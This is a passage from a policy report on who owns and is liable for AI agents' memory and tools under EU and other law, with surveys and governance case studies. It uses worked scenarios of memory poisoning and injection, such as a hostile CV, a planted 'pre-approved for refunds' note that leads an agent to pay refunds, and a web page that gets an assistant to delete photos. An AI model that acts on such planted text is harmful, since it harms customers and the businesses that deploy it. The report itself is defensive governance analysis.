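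A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Its memory would change daily, but it is unclear whether a year of new notes, or one new tool, counts as a significant change in design. The same amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, but the list doesn't give anyone a duty over an agent's memory or tools.

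### Providers, deployers and tool suppliers under the Act

The provider of a high-risk system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The retailer built the hiring agent for itself, so it is both provider and deployer. A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general AI office assistant to rank job applicants.

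#### Security duties

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. The duty lasts for the system's whole life. The retailer would therefore have to protect the hiring agent's memory even though the platform vendor hosts it.

But Article 15 does not mention memory. It lists several kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate, but it defines data poisoning as manipulation of training data, much as ETSI's standard does. The hostile CV fits better under inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The list is not exhaustive, so the general duty probably covers false memories, but that duty does not specify whether recording each entry's source would be enough.

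Another part of Article 15 requires providers to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The hiring agent's note about the college is an example. But the rule applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and lawyers could disagree about whether saving a note counts as learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15.

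#### Oversight and logs

The deployer's duties are more practical. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think that even correct use presents a serious risk. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an owner with real power. But those people oversee the system's operation, and on a managed platform they may be unable to inspect or correct what it has stored.

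Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor's memory manager created the false note, the vendor may hold the record of how it did so, and the deployer's duty would not cover that record. Six months may also be too short, because if the retailer hires once a year, it could lawfully delete the log of the hostile CV before the note affects anyone.

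#### Written agreements with suppliers

The Act's main rule on tools is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the hiring agent, these agreements could require the platform vendor to record the source of each memory entry and the connector's publisher to announce changes in advance. The Act leaves such terms to the companies. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms but doesn't have to.

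The European Union's amendments made breaches of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new wording refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only supplies a connector is none of these. Read literally, the wording might allow the retailer to be fined for having no agreement, but not the publisher that refused to sign one.

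The rule exempts anyone who makes tools, services or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless the item is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption probably covers many MCP servers. It protects volunteers who could not answer every company's questions, but the provider must still secure the system. A retailer that uses a free connector must therefore examine its code or pay someone else to do so.

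A hosted service doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption just because it is free. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that free web services seldom come with an open-source licence. An agent may first call such a service while running, and its operator may never learn that the service has become part of a high-risk system, so getting a written agreement beforehand would be nearly impossible.

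Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information from further up the chain would pass from one supplier to the next. The retailer would ask its platform vendor about the model, and the vendor would ask the model's developer. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use, as long as their own conduct didn't contradict this.

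This would spare a search engine from answering thousands of questionnaires, and it would suit a platform that hosts memory under contract. But it would work badly for a connector that a manager adds with a few clicks, because the publisher could escape the duty even if the connector's results regularly carry hostile text. Schnurr's project also had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might benefit from a narrower duty. The paper says those companies bear no responsibility for its contents.

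Official guidance may settle some of this. The European Commission said in May that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

#### Risk ownership inside model developers

The clearest official text on who should own a risk applies to a different group, the developers of general-purpose AI models. The EU's code of practice for these models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the code's Commitment 8 must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

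That would prevent an organisation from naming an owner who lacks the means to act. But the commitment covers only systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, so it doesn't require a deployer to make anyone responsible for a refund agent's memory.

### Who pays when an agent is defective

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), injured people seeking compensation must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

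The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A company that develops an AI system is therefore a manufacturer. Suppose a consumer buys an assistant that tidies the files on a home computer. An attacker uses a web page to plant a false memory that a folder of family photographs is a duplicate, and the assistant later deletes the folder. The directive covers the loss of private data, as well as death, injury and damage to property. If a court found the assistant defective, its manufacturer would have to pay compensation, and could not pay less because an attacker had also contributed to the loss.

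Makers of components can be liable too. If the manufacturer built another company's memory service into the assistant, and a defect in that service made the assistant defective, the consumer could claim the full loss from either company. The two companies would then settle between themselves how to share it.

A manufacturer's responsibility for a connected tool depends on whether it performed, authorised or consented to the connection. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible. A company whose assistant supports MCP would therefore not automatically be responsible for every server that a user adds. It would be in a weaker position if it had connected the server itself.

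A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update within its control. A vendor that hosts an agent or can update it keeps that control long after the sale. If researchers discovered in 2028 how to plant false memories in an agent, the vendor could not rely on the agent having seemed safe in 2027.

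The directive also helps claimants who cannot trace a failure. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A consumer would not have to find the exact step at which an agent went wrong, which researchers often cannot find even with complete logs.

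The retailer could not recover any of its $4,800 under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover purely financial losses. The directive also doesn't cover a privacy breach alone, so someone whose private messages leak through an agent's memory would need to rely on another law. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a paid product is still liable for that product.

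### Security duties for software makers

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires manufacturers to secure "products with digital elements", which include most commercial software that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its design duties begin on 11 December 2027.

#### Reporting

A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. A supplier that quietly fixes a flaw attackers are already using would break this reporting rule. The rule doesn't apply to flaws that only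 researchers have found.

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 came before the reporting duty began, but a similar release after it began could fall under it. Severe incidents include those that can introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems. If LiteLLM's maker supplies the package commercially in the EU, a compromised release process would clearly warrant a report.

The Act is less clear about when a manufacturer must report a poisoned memory. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and an agent that obeys hostile text arguably has one. But if every successful prompt injection counted, a manufacturer might have to file reports constantly about a weakness that has no complete fix.

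#### Design

Several of the design duties fit agent memory well. Based on an assessment of the product's risks, the manufacturer must protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised, record relevant activity such as changes to data, and let users permanently remove their data. Together, these duties could require a log of what enters memory, which the Coalition for Secure AI's list of records leaves out.

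The fit isn't perfect. In the refund case, the agent had permission to write notes, so a vendor could argue that the retailer had authorised the false note. A button that removes all data also wouldn't help a customer who needs to remove only one entry and everything derived from it.

For tools, the manufacturer must check the components it includes, even free ones, and list at least the main ones in a software bill of materials. A company that sells an agent with a free connector built in must therefore check that connector. The manufacturer must also provide security updates for a support period, which is normally at least five years.

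A recital in the European Union's 2026 amendments restates that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

#### When an MCP server is covered

Whether an MCP server falls under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on how it reaches its users.

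| Situation | Position under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| A company supplies a server commercially, and customers install it | Covered |
| A volunteer publishes a free server with no commercial activity | Not covered |
| A foundation supports free code intended for commercial use | Lighter duties as an "open-source software steward", without fines |
| A company runs the server itself, and customers only connect to it | Usually not covered on its own. Covered if it is the maker's own remote part of an installed product that needs it to work |
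| A retailer builds a server for its own use | Not covered |

The Agentic AI Foundation could be a steward for MCP's software kits. The Act does not cover the refund agent, because the retailer built it for its own use and never supplied it to anyone. It probably does not cover the vendor's memory service either, if customers use that service only over the internet. Some cloud companies have security duties under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, but those duties apply to the companies' systems in general and do not specify what an agent may remember.

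### Memory as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It covers the refund case because the false note is about an identifiable customer.

The GDPR's main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for the controller, under its instructions. In the refund case, the retailer is the controller and the platform vendor is normally its processor. The retailer must have a contract with the vendor that covers security, help with customers' requests, and the deletion or return of data when the service ends. Each company also has its own duty to keep the data secure.

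A managed memory service can blur these roles. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data-protection authorities, lets a processor choose technical details, but the controller must make the essential decisions, such as which data to use and how long to keep it. If the vendor's memory manager determines on its own what to extract from tickets and keeps the results indefinitely, the vendor may be acting partly as a controller. The vendor clearly becomes a controller if it uses the memories for its own purposes, such as improving a different product.

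The publisher of the ticket connector is probably a processor if it hosts the connector and handles tickets for the retailer. If it only publishes code that the retailer runs, it handles no personal data and may have no duty, since the GDPR merely encourages it to design the code with privacy in mind.

The GDPR also requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. The false note, "Pre-approved for refunds", was an inaccurate statement about a customer, so the retailer had a legal reason to look for such errors before the agent paid anything. Few privacy teams would think to test an agent's memory for them. The duty covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a false note about a supplier that is a company, or to the hiring agent's note about a college.

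When a customer has a right to erasure, the controller must normally act within a month. It must also tell anyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The duty to erase also covers summaries and profile entries written from the original message if they still relate to the customer. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* showed that current products make this duty hard to perform. Its tests were stricter than the law in some respects, but choosing a product that cannot delete data does not excuse the controller.

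Data-protection authorities have begun to apply these rules to agents. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in a report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. It also said that dividing controller and processor roles along the supply chain is difficult. In February, Spain's authority, the AEPD, issued guidance that treats memory as a separate data-protection risk and expects controllers to manage it. Neither document changes who holds the legal duties. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board also plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

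### Rulings and rules outside the EU

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

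The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision is weak authority on agents with tools, because it doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot took no actions. It still suggests how a tribunal might treat a retailer that blames its software.

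California has since put a similar idea into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the refund agent wrongly closed an innocent customer's account because of a false memory, neither the retailer nor the model's developer could use that argument. Each could still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that another company was more at fault, and the statute does not determine how the companies should share the loss.

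Financial supervisors regulate more of how a company is run. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. Its binding standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, makes the board ultimately accountable for overseeing operational risk, which includes failures of technology and suppliers. A firm must keep a register of its material service providers, have formal agreements with them, and manage the risks from the companies those providers depend on.

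Under CPS 230, an Australian bank that ran the refund agent could not leave responsibility for the memory store entirely to the vendor. It would also have to consider the model developer behind the vendor. But the stricter rules apply only to "material" providers, such as those that support critical operations. A free ticket connector might not qualify, even if it could lead the agent to make a payment. CPS 230 was not written for agents, so the bank would have to work out for itself that an agent's memory is an operational risk.

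The EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. Banks and similar institutions that already have governance duties under financial law fulfil this requirement by complying with those duties, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 26.

### Paying for harm without fixing the cause

Deciding which company is liable to an injured person may not settle which company must run a safeguard, because the two can be different. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal decided that the airline owed the customer money. It did not order anyone to correct the chatbot, and it had no reason to decide whether the airline's web team, its fares department or a supplier should do so.

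Having to pay damages can persuade a company to fix a fault, but only if the damages are large enough compared with the cost of the fix. If an agent's false memories led to ten $800 claims a year, and keeping a proper record of each memory's source cost $50,000 a year, a company that considered only its own costs would pay the claims. Most people who lose small amounts never sue, which weakens the incentive further.

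Another problem with shared liability is that the consumer whose photographs were deleted might recover full compensation from the assistant's manufacturer, even though only the memory service could repair the fault. The manufacturer could sue the memory service for a contribution, but the case might take years. The manufacturer might also have waived that right by contract, which the Product Liability Directive allows when the software supplier is a small company. Meanwhile, the service would keep running with the same fault unless a contract or a regulator made its operator act.

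A law can also impose a duty without entitling the injured party to compensation. If a connector's manufacturer neglects its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the fine goes to the state, and the retailer must seek its $4,800 under its contract or national law.

Most of these laws also assign responsibility to the company as a whole, as "the provider", "the controller" or "the manufacturer", and not to its data, security or product team. The AI Act's rule on human oversight and APRA's rule on boards are partial exceptions. A retailer could therefore know exactly which claims it must pay and still have nobody who checks its agent's memory.

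The table gives each rule's main duty or liability, who holds it, and important cases that it leaves out.

| Rule and start date | Duty or liability | Holder | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15: 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Keep the system resilient to attack | Provider of a high-risk system | The refund agent, and older systems whose design hasn't changed significantly |
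| AI Act, Article 26: same dates | Oversee and monitor the system, and keep its logs | Deployer of a high-risk system | Logs that only a supplier controls |
| AI Act, Article 25(4): same dates | Agree in writing on information, access and help | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | Free and open-source tools. Unclear for services an agent first calls while running |
| Product Liability Directive: products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost private data | Manufacturers of products and components | Companies' losses, purely financial losses and non-commercial open-source software |
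| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting: 11 September 2026 | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturer, with lighter duties for open-source stewards | Agents built for internal use, and most services used only online |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design: 11 December 2027 | Protect stored data, record changes, check components and supply updates | Manufacturer | The same cases |
| GDPR: May 2018 | Keep personal data secure and accurate, and erase it when required | Controller, with the processor's help and its own security duty | Memories about no identifiable person, and publishers that handle no personal data |
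| California AB 316: 1 January 2026 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Anyone sued who developed, modified or used the AI | Which company should run which safeguard |
| APRA's CPS 230: 1 July 2025 | Manage operational risk, including risk from suppliers | The regulated firm, with its board ultimately accountable | Firms outside finance. Agreements and registers cover only material suppliers |

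## How organisations assign owners, and whether it works

Most of these laws assign responsibility to the company but not to particular people within it, so each organisation has to decide who will look after an agent's memory and tools. The original survey reports support a narrower conclusion than the one articles often draw from them, which is that nobody is in charge.

### What the surveys asked

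HiddenLayer (2026), which sells software for securing AI, reports that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. Its press release gives neither the survey question nor the possible answers, so "conflict" could mean a brief disagreement or a long dispute between departments. In its previous edition, HiddenLayer reported that 76% had an "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. Because the wording changed, the two figures can't show whether companies are settling the matter. HiddenLayer also describes its sample inconsistently, as 250 IT and security leaders in the press release and as "500+ security professionals" on the report's web page, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026).

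Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) is the source of another common figure, that only 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte omits the survey question here, though it prints it under most of its charts, so readers can't tell what counted as "mature". The companies answered in the summer of 2025, when only 23% were using agents even moderately, and a company with one experimental agent may not need a mature model yet. Since 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, the position may have changed considerably.

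*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey that asked who determines how agents sign in and what they can access. Of the respondents, 28% named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the team that manages identities, while another 9% reported no clear owner. Companies choose different teams, but more than three quarters of respondents named one of those four functions as the main owner. The survey therefore does not support the headline "At most companies, nobody knows" in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).

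Baron also reports who respondents hold responsible when an agent does something unintended. Security or IT came first with 28%, followed by development with 25% and business or product owners with 18%. Another 15% were unsure, 9% said several teams shared responsibility, and 6% named the user who started the task. The published results don't show how often the same respondent gave different answers to the two questions, so we can't tell how many companies have one team that grants access and another that is responsible for what the agent does with it.

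ISACA (2026), a professional body for auditors and security staff, ran a survey about AI systems in general. Of the respondents, 28% said the board or executives would ultimately be responsible for harm or a serious error, and 20% did not know who would be. The survey also found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39% did not know whether a documented process for shutting one down existed. These figures measure what respondents know. A privacy officer might not know how to stop an agent that an engineer could switch off in a minute, though that would still be a problem if the privacy officer noticed the harm first.

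| Survey | Respondents and date | Sponsor | Question about ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders, published March 2026 | HiddenLayer | Conflict over ownership of AI security controls, without the exact wording |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries, August–September 2025 | Deloitte, which advises companies on AI | Whether a company has a mature model for governing agents, without the exact wording |
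| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit, which sells access management for agents and helped write the questions | Who determines agents' sign-in and access, and who is responsible for unintended actions |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, security, privacy and technology, published March 2026 | ISACA, which sells AI training and credentials | Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error |

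None of these figures concerns agent memory or a particular kind of tool. HiddenLayer lists memory poisoning among the threats companies should watch, but its ownership figure covers AI security controls as a whole. Baron notes that the alliance did not measure whether organisations used MCP. A respondent could therefore truthfully say that the security team owns agent access even if nobody at the company checked what its agents stored. The figures also do not show whether an owner has the power to remove a memory entry or disconnect a tool.

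### Arrangements in use

Organisations and their suppliers describe six main ways of assigning this work. The table shows how the retailer in the refund case could use each one.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who operates it | Who can stop the agent | If the owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named human owner | Head of customer operations | The owner, with a technical administrator | The owner, if the retailer grants that power | A deputy or manager must take over |
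| Central register | Executive responsible for AI | Governance staff | Nobody, through the register alone | The entry is wrong until someone updates it |
| Platform team that also runs memory and execution controls | Head of engineering | Platform engineers | Platform engineers | The team continues under a new head |
| Approved-tool list and gateway | Security team and the agent's owner | Security or platform engineers | Gateway operators, by blocking its tools | Old approvals stay in force until someone reviews them |
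| Rules on memory retention and origin | The agent's owner, with privacy and security advice | Software team and platform vendor | Nobody, through the rules alone | Rules continue, but nobody settles disputed entries |
| Contract terms with tool hosts | The manager who signs, with legal advice | The supplier and a contract manager | The retailer, by disconnecting the tool, or the supplier, by withdrawing it | The contract still binds the supplier, but its warnings may go to an unused mailbox |

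#### A named person for each agent

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID product gives each agent its own identity and assigns people to it. "Owners" handle setup and credentials, while "sponsors" are accountable for the agent's purpose and make decisions such as whether to keep it. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor. Sponsors come from the business side and have no technical administrative access, so they have to ask an owner to change an agent's credentials.

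Microsoft's guidance is less clear about what happens when a sponsor leaves. One guide states that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the transfer happens "silently" without certain automated workflows. But Simform, a software company, argues from the technical documentation that the transfer happens only if an administrator has set up the task and the organisation's directory lists the sponsor's manager.

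A company could check this in its own systems by removing a test account and seeing who inherits the agent. Even if the transfer works, the retailer's new sponsor might not know that the agent can pay refunds. The workflows that Microsoft describes can email the manager and any co-sponsors. A company can also make a group the sponsor so one departure matters less, but then each member may expect another to act.

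Naming an owner helps less if nobody can tell which agent did what. In Baron's survey, which allowed more than one answer, 43% of organisations ran agents through shared service accounts, 31% ran them through an employee's identity, and 36% gave agents their own identities. Only 32% could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

Controlling an agent's identity also doesn't control its memory. If the retailer disabled the refund agent's account, the false note would remain in the memory store, where another agent with access could still read it.

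#### Registers and platform teams

IMDA recommends that organisations issue all agent identities from one central system and link each to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Linking to a department is the weakest option, since a company could then follow the advice without naming anyone.

A register will miss any agents that people don't report. One AI leader interviewed by Deloitte discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running. A Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), commissioned by Token Security, found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. According to The Paypers, the survey covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security sells products for securing agents' identities, so it benefits from alarm about unknown agents, but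 the finding is a good reason to search for agents as well as asking staff to declare them.

A platform team runs the software that all the company's agents use, so it could make every memory entry carry a source and an expiry date, apply the same limits to every agent's actions, and shut an agent down quickly. But platform engineers would not usually know whether a particular customer deserves a refund, so they still need somebody from the business to judge disputed entries.

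Baron's results suggest that many organisations use fairly blunt methods to stop agents. Asked how they limit an agent's access, 49% of respondents said they disable its identity, 49% revoke its active sessions and 42% terminate the computing environment it runs in. Only 33% can change its access policies in real time, and 7% have no clear mechanism. Shutting down the environment would have stopped the refunds, but if the retailer restarted the agent without cleaning its memory, the agent could retrieve the same note and start issuing refunds again.

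#### Gateways

A gateway is a program that sits between agents and their tools and blocks any call its rules do not allow. It enforces the company's list of approved tools on every call that passes through it, so the company does not have to rely on employees remembering the list. Employees can still bypass the gateway by connecting a tool directly, so the company also has to block other routes.

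The gateway's operators can cut off a tool for every agent at once, for example if its publisher releases a malicious version. However, they cannot decide alone which tools to allow. The retailer's gateway would have allowed both the ticket connector and the payments tool, because the agent needed both. Someone who understood the refund process would have had to add a rule requiring a matching approval in the order system for each payment.

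### How three organisations divide the work

#### PwC Singapore

PwC Singapore's system for drafting internal reports is one of the clearest published examples. Users choose the sections they need, and three agents, working mainly in sequence, retrieve source material and write a draft from PwC's templates. According to IMDA, four groups divide the work.

The use case owner, who is accountable for the system, confirms that it serves a legitimate business need and makes sure people oversee it. The technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls for tools, models, access rights and connected data sources. The AI Factory, which built the system, configures the tools, writes the prompts and connects approved knowledge bases. It also watches for changes in the underlying model and manages updates instead of leaving them to users. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy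 and completeness before anyone relies on it.

The AI Factory therefore operates the tools, and the risk team gives independent advice on them. It is less clear who is responsible for memory. The AI Factory connects the knowledge bases, which count as memory under IMDA's broad definition, but the case study doesn't mention anything the agents store for themselves. They may store nothing between reports, in which case PwC doesn't need to assign an owner for that kind of memory. The case study also doesn't identify who approves a knowledge base, who can stop the agents, or who takes over when the use case owner leaves.

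The retailer could copy most of this division of work. Its head of customer operations would be the use case owner, and its software team would do the AI Factory's work. The specialists' role is harder to copy because a person reviews every PwC draft before use, while the retailer's agent paid refunds without review.

#### The Australian government

The Australian government has written much more about memory. Its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) sets rules for most federal departments in the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The current version took effect on 15 December 2025. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* requires each department to choose one or more officials accountable for carrying out the policy. Each use of AI within the policy's scope must also have an "accountable use case owner", who assesses its impact, monitors it and repeats the assessment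 when necessary.

Departments record these owners in a register and share it with the DTA every six months. The register must include the owner's name and email address, a description of the system and its risk ratings, but it has no required field for an agent's memory or tools. Departments may split the owner's accountability between business and technology staff, and owners can delegate their tasks. A department must notify the DTA when an accountable official changes, but for use case owners the standard only recommends reviewing the register periodically, so a former employee could stay listed for months.

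On 4 June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced additional guidance for agents, meant to let authorised staff monitor an agent, intervene and stop it. The guidance separates what departments "must" do from what they "should" do. The agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires human accountability for an agent's decisions but only recommends managing its memory.

Under the guidance, departments should define when an agent uses memory, what it may store, how long it keeps entries, and how staff can audit and purge them. They should also protect memory from leaks and poisoning, and set rules for entries that contradict each other. In its introduction to the guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency also tells departments to define the "provenance" of memories, meaning where they came from. The detailed list leaves provenance out, even though a record of the source would have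 exposed the false refund note.

Most of the advice on tools is also optional. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Design* advises departments to list the tools each agent needs, block access to others, and keep approvals for high-impact tools. The agency's *Integrate* recommends approved interfaces and a log of agents' activity across tools. Neither document names the person who should approve a tool. *Design* does make some safeguards mandatory, including a separate identity for each agent and technical requirements for a "kill switch" to stop it.

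The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* requires departments to watch their agents continuously, and its suggested checks include poisoned memories and misused tools. The agency's *Decommission* requires departments to remove an agent's own memory when they retire the agent. Yet departments are only advised to set rules on what an agent may store while in use.

Even the word "must" is weaker than it appears, because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes the guidance as best practice that departments are "expected to apply". Under the policy, accountable officials are asked to consider "strongly encouraging" use of the technical standard that the guidance extends, and a department can record in the register that it has not applied that standard.

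#### The DTA's own systems

The Digital Transformation Agency says that each of its IT systems has an accountable system owner and each of its uses of AI has an executive sponsor. The system owner applies the government's assurance process to new uses of AI and finds a suitable sponsor. The owner and sponsor are together responsible for implementing AI safely.

A memory store is part of an IT system, so this arrangement gives agent memory a plausible owner even though it doesn't mention memory. It would also pair someone who knows the technology with someone who can judge the business risk. But the statement doesn't specify which of them decides if the sponsor wants an agent to remember more and the system owner wants it to remember less.

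The Department of Finance gives some oversight of AI to a committee, chaired jointly by its accountable official and its chief AI officer. A committee can continue when members leave, but it is poorly suited to stopping an agent in the middle of the night, so it would need to give that power to someone on duty.

The DTA's guidance on agents is the only one of these documents that explicitly covers an agent's memory. It assigns the work to "agencies" but doesn't specify which role inside them should do it.

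### Whether naming an owner reduces harm

A named owner might notice problems sooner, or act faster because nobody else has to agree. But naming an owner might achieve nothing if the owner has no power, or it could make colleagues less watchful because they assume the owner is checking.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored each on the maturity of its responsible AI practices. Those with the clearest ownership, such as a dedicated AI governance role, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where no function was clearly accountable.

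This is weak evidence that owners prevent harm. Governance is one of the five things McKinsey scores, so clear ownership may itself raise an organisation's score. Spending could also explain some of the gap, since organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI scored higher too. A maturity score also measures an organisation's practices rather than what happens to its customers. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, while the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at about 8%. Wider use of AI may have offset the benefit of better practices, so the steady rate doesn't show that those practices failed.

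Surveys also disagree widely about how common incidents are. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security found that 65% of organisations had experienced incidents involving agents in the past year, about eight times McKinsey's figure for AI incidents of any kind. The two surveys took place at nearly the same time, so they probably counted different things. Assigning an owner could also raise the reported number even as the damage fell, because an owner who started looking would find incidents that the company used to miss. HiddenLayer found that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the previous 12 months.

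Evidence that particular controls work is stronger. Gao and colleagues tested a combination of memory defences that stopped most of the attacks that had worked without them. For tools, BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Threat* (2026) reports a survey in which 76% of organisations that gave AI systems excessive permissions had incidents, compared with 17% of those that kept permissions to a minimum. Permissions may not explain the whole difference, because careful organisations probably take other precautions too, and some organisations may have discovered their excessive permissions only after an incident. But the result is consistent with tests in which Ma and colleagues blocked database commands that exceeded a server's limits.

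None of this shows that naming an owner works. A filter stops the same attacks whether a named manager or an anonymous team operates it, as long as somebody installs it and keeps it running. OCBC, a Singapore bank, also limits its agents, which draft memos on the sources of private banking clients' wealth. The agents cannot start work by themselves or make decisions, and employees must validate the memos. Those limits plausibly reduce harm, but IMDA's case study gives no error rates from before or after the bank introduced them.

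Incident reviews also don't establish whether assigning owners works. LiteLLM's maintainers were responsible for their release process and could change it, yet in March 2026 attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of the package. Clear ownership didn't prevent the attack, though LiteLLM's security record might have been worse without it.

There appears to be no published before-and-after study, audit or incident review that isolates the effect of naming an owner for an agent's memory or tools. A company or government with several hundred agents could run one. It would first give every agent the same logs, memory filters and tool limits, so that differences in technology could not explain the result. It would then assign the agents at random to three groups:

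- In the first group, responsibility stays with a general team.
- In the second, the register names one person for each agent, who gets no new powers.
- In the third, the named person can also limit what the agent stores, have entries removed and suspend its tools.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of only naming an owner, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of giving that owner powers. Researchers could plant harmless false notes in the agents' memories and change the description of a test tool, without telling the owners when. They would measure how long people took to notice, how long the agents kept relying on the false notes, and whether anyone removed the copies in summaries and backups. They should also record false alarms and hours of work, because an owner who suspends a useful agent every week also does harm.

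The size of the study depends on which outcome it measures. If general teams found 40% of planted notes within a week and named owners found 60%, a study with about 95 agents in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Real incidents are rarer, so a study of them would need more agents. If 8% of agents had a serious incident each year and having a named owner halved that rate, each group would need about 550 agents. Both numbers would rise if one person owned several agents, because the results for those agents would not be independent.

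Some organisations would object to leaving agents without an owner for an experiment. They could leave only low-risk agents without one, or assign owners to all agents in random order over a year, since few companies could assign them all at once anyway.

A cheaper method would be to study what happens when owners leave. If an agent's owner leaves and nobody takes over for two months, researchers could compare how quickly staff handle problems before, during and after the gap. This would be less convincing than random assignment, because people may leave troubled projects more often than successful ones. The Australian registers could supply some of the data, since departments already send the DTA the names of use case owners every six months. The DTA would first have to add fields for incidents, memory and tools.
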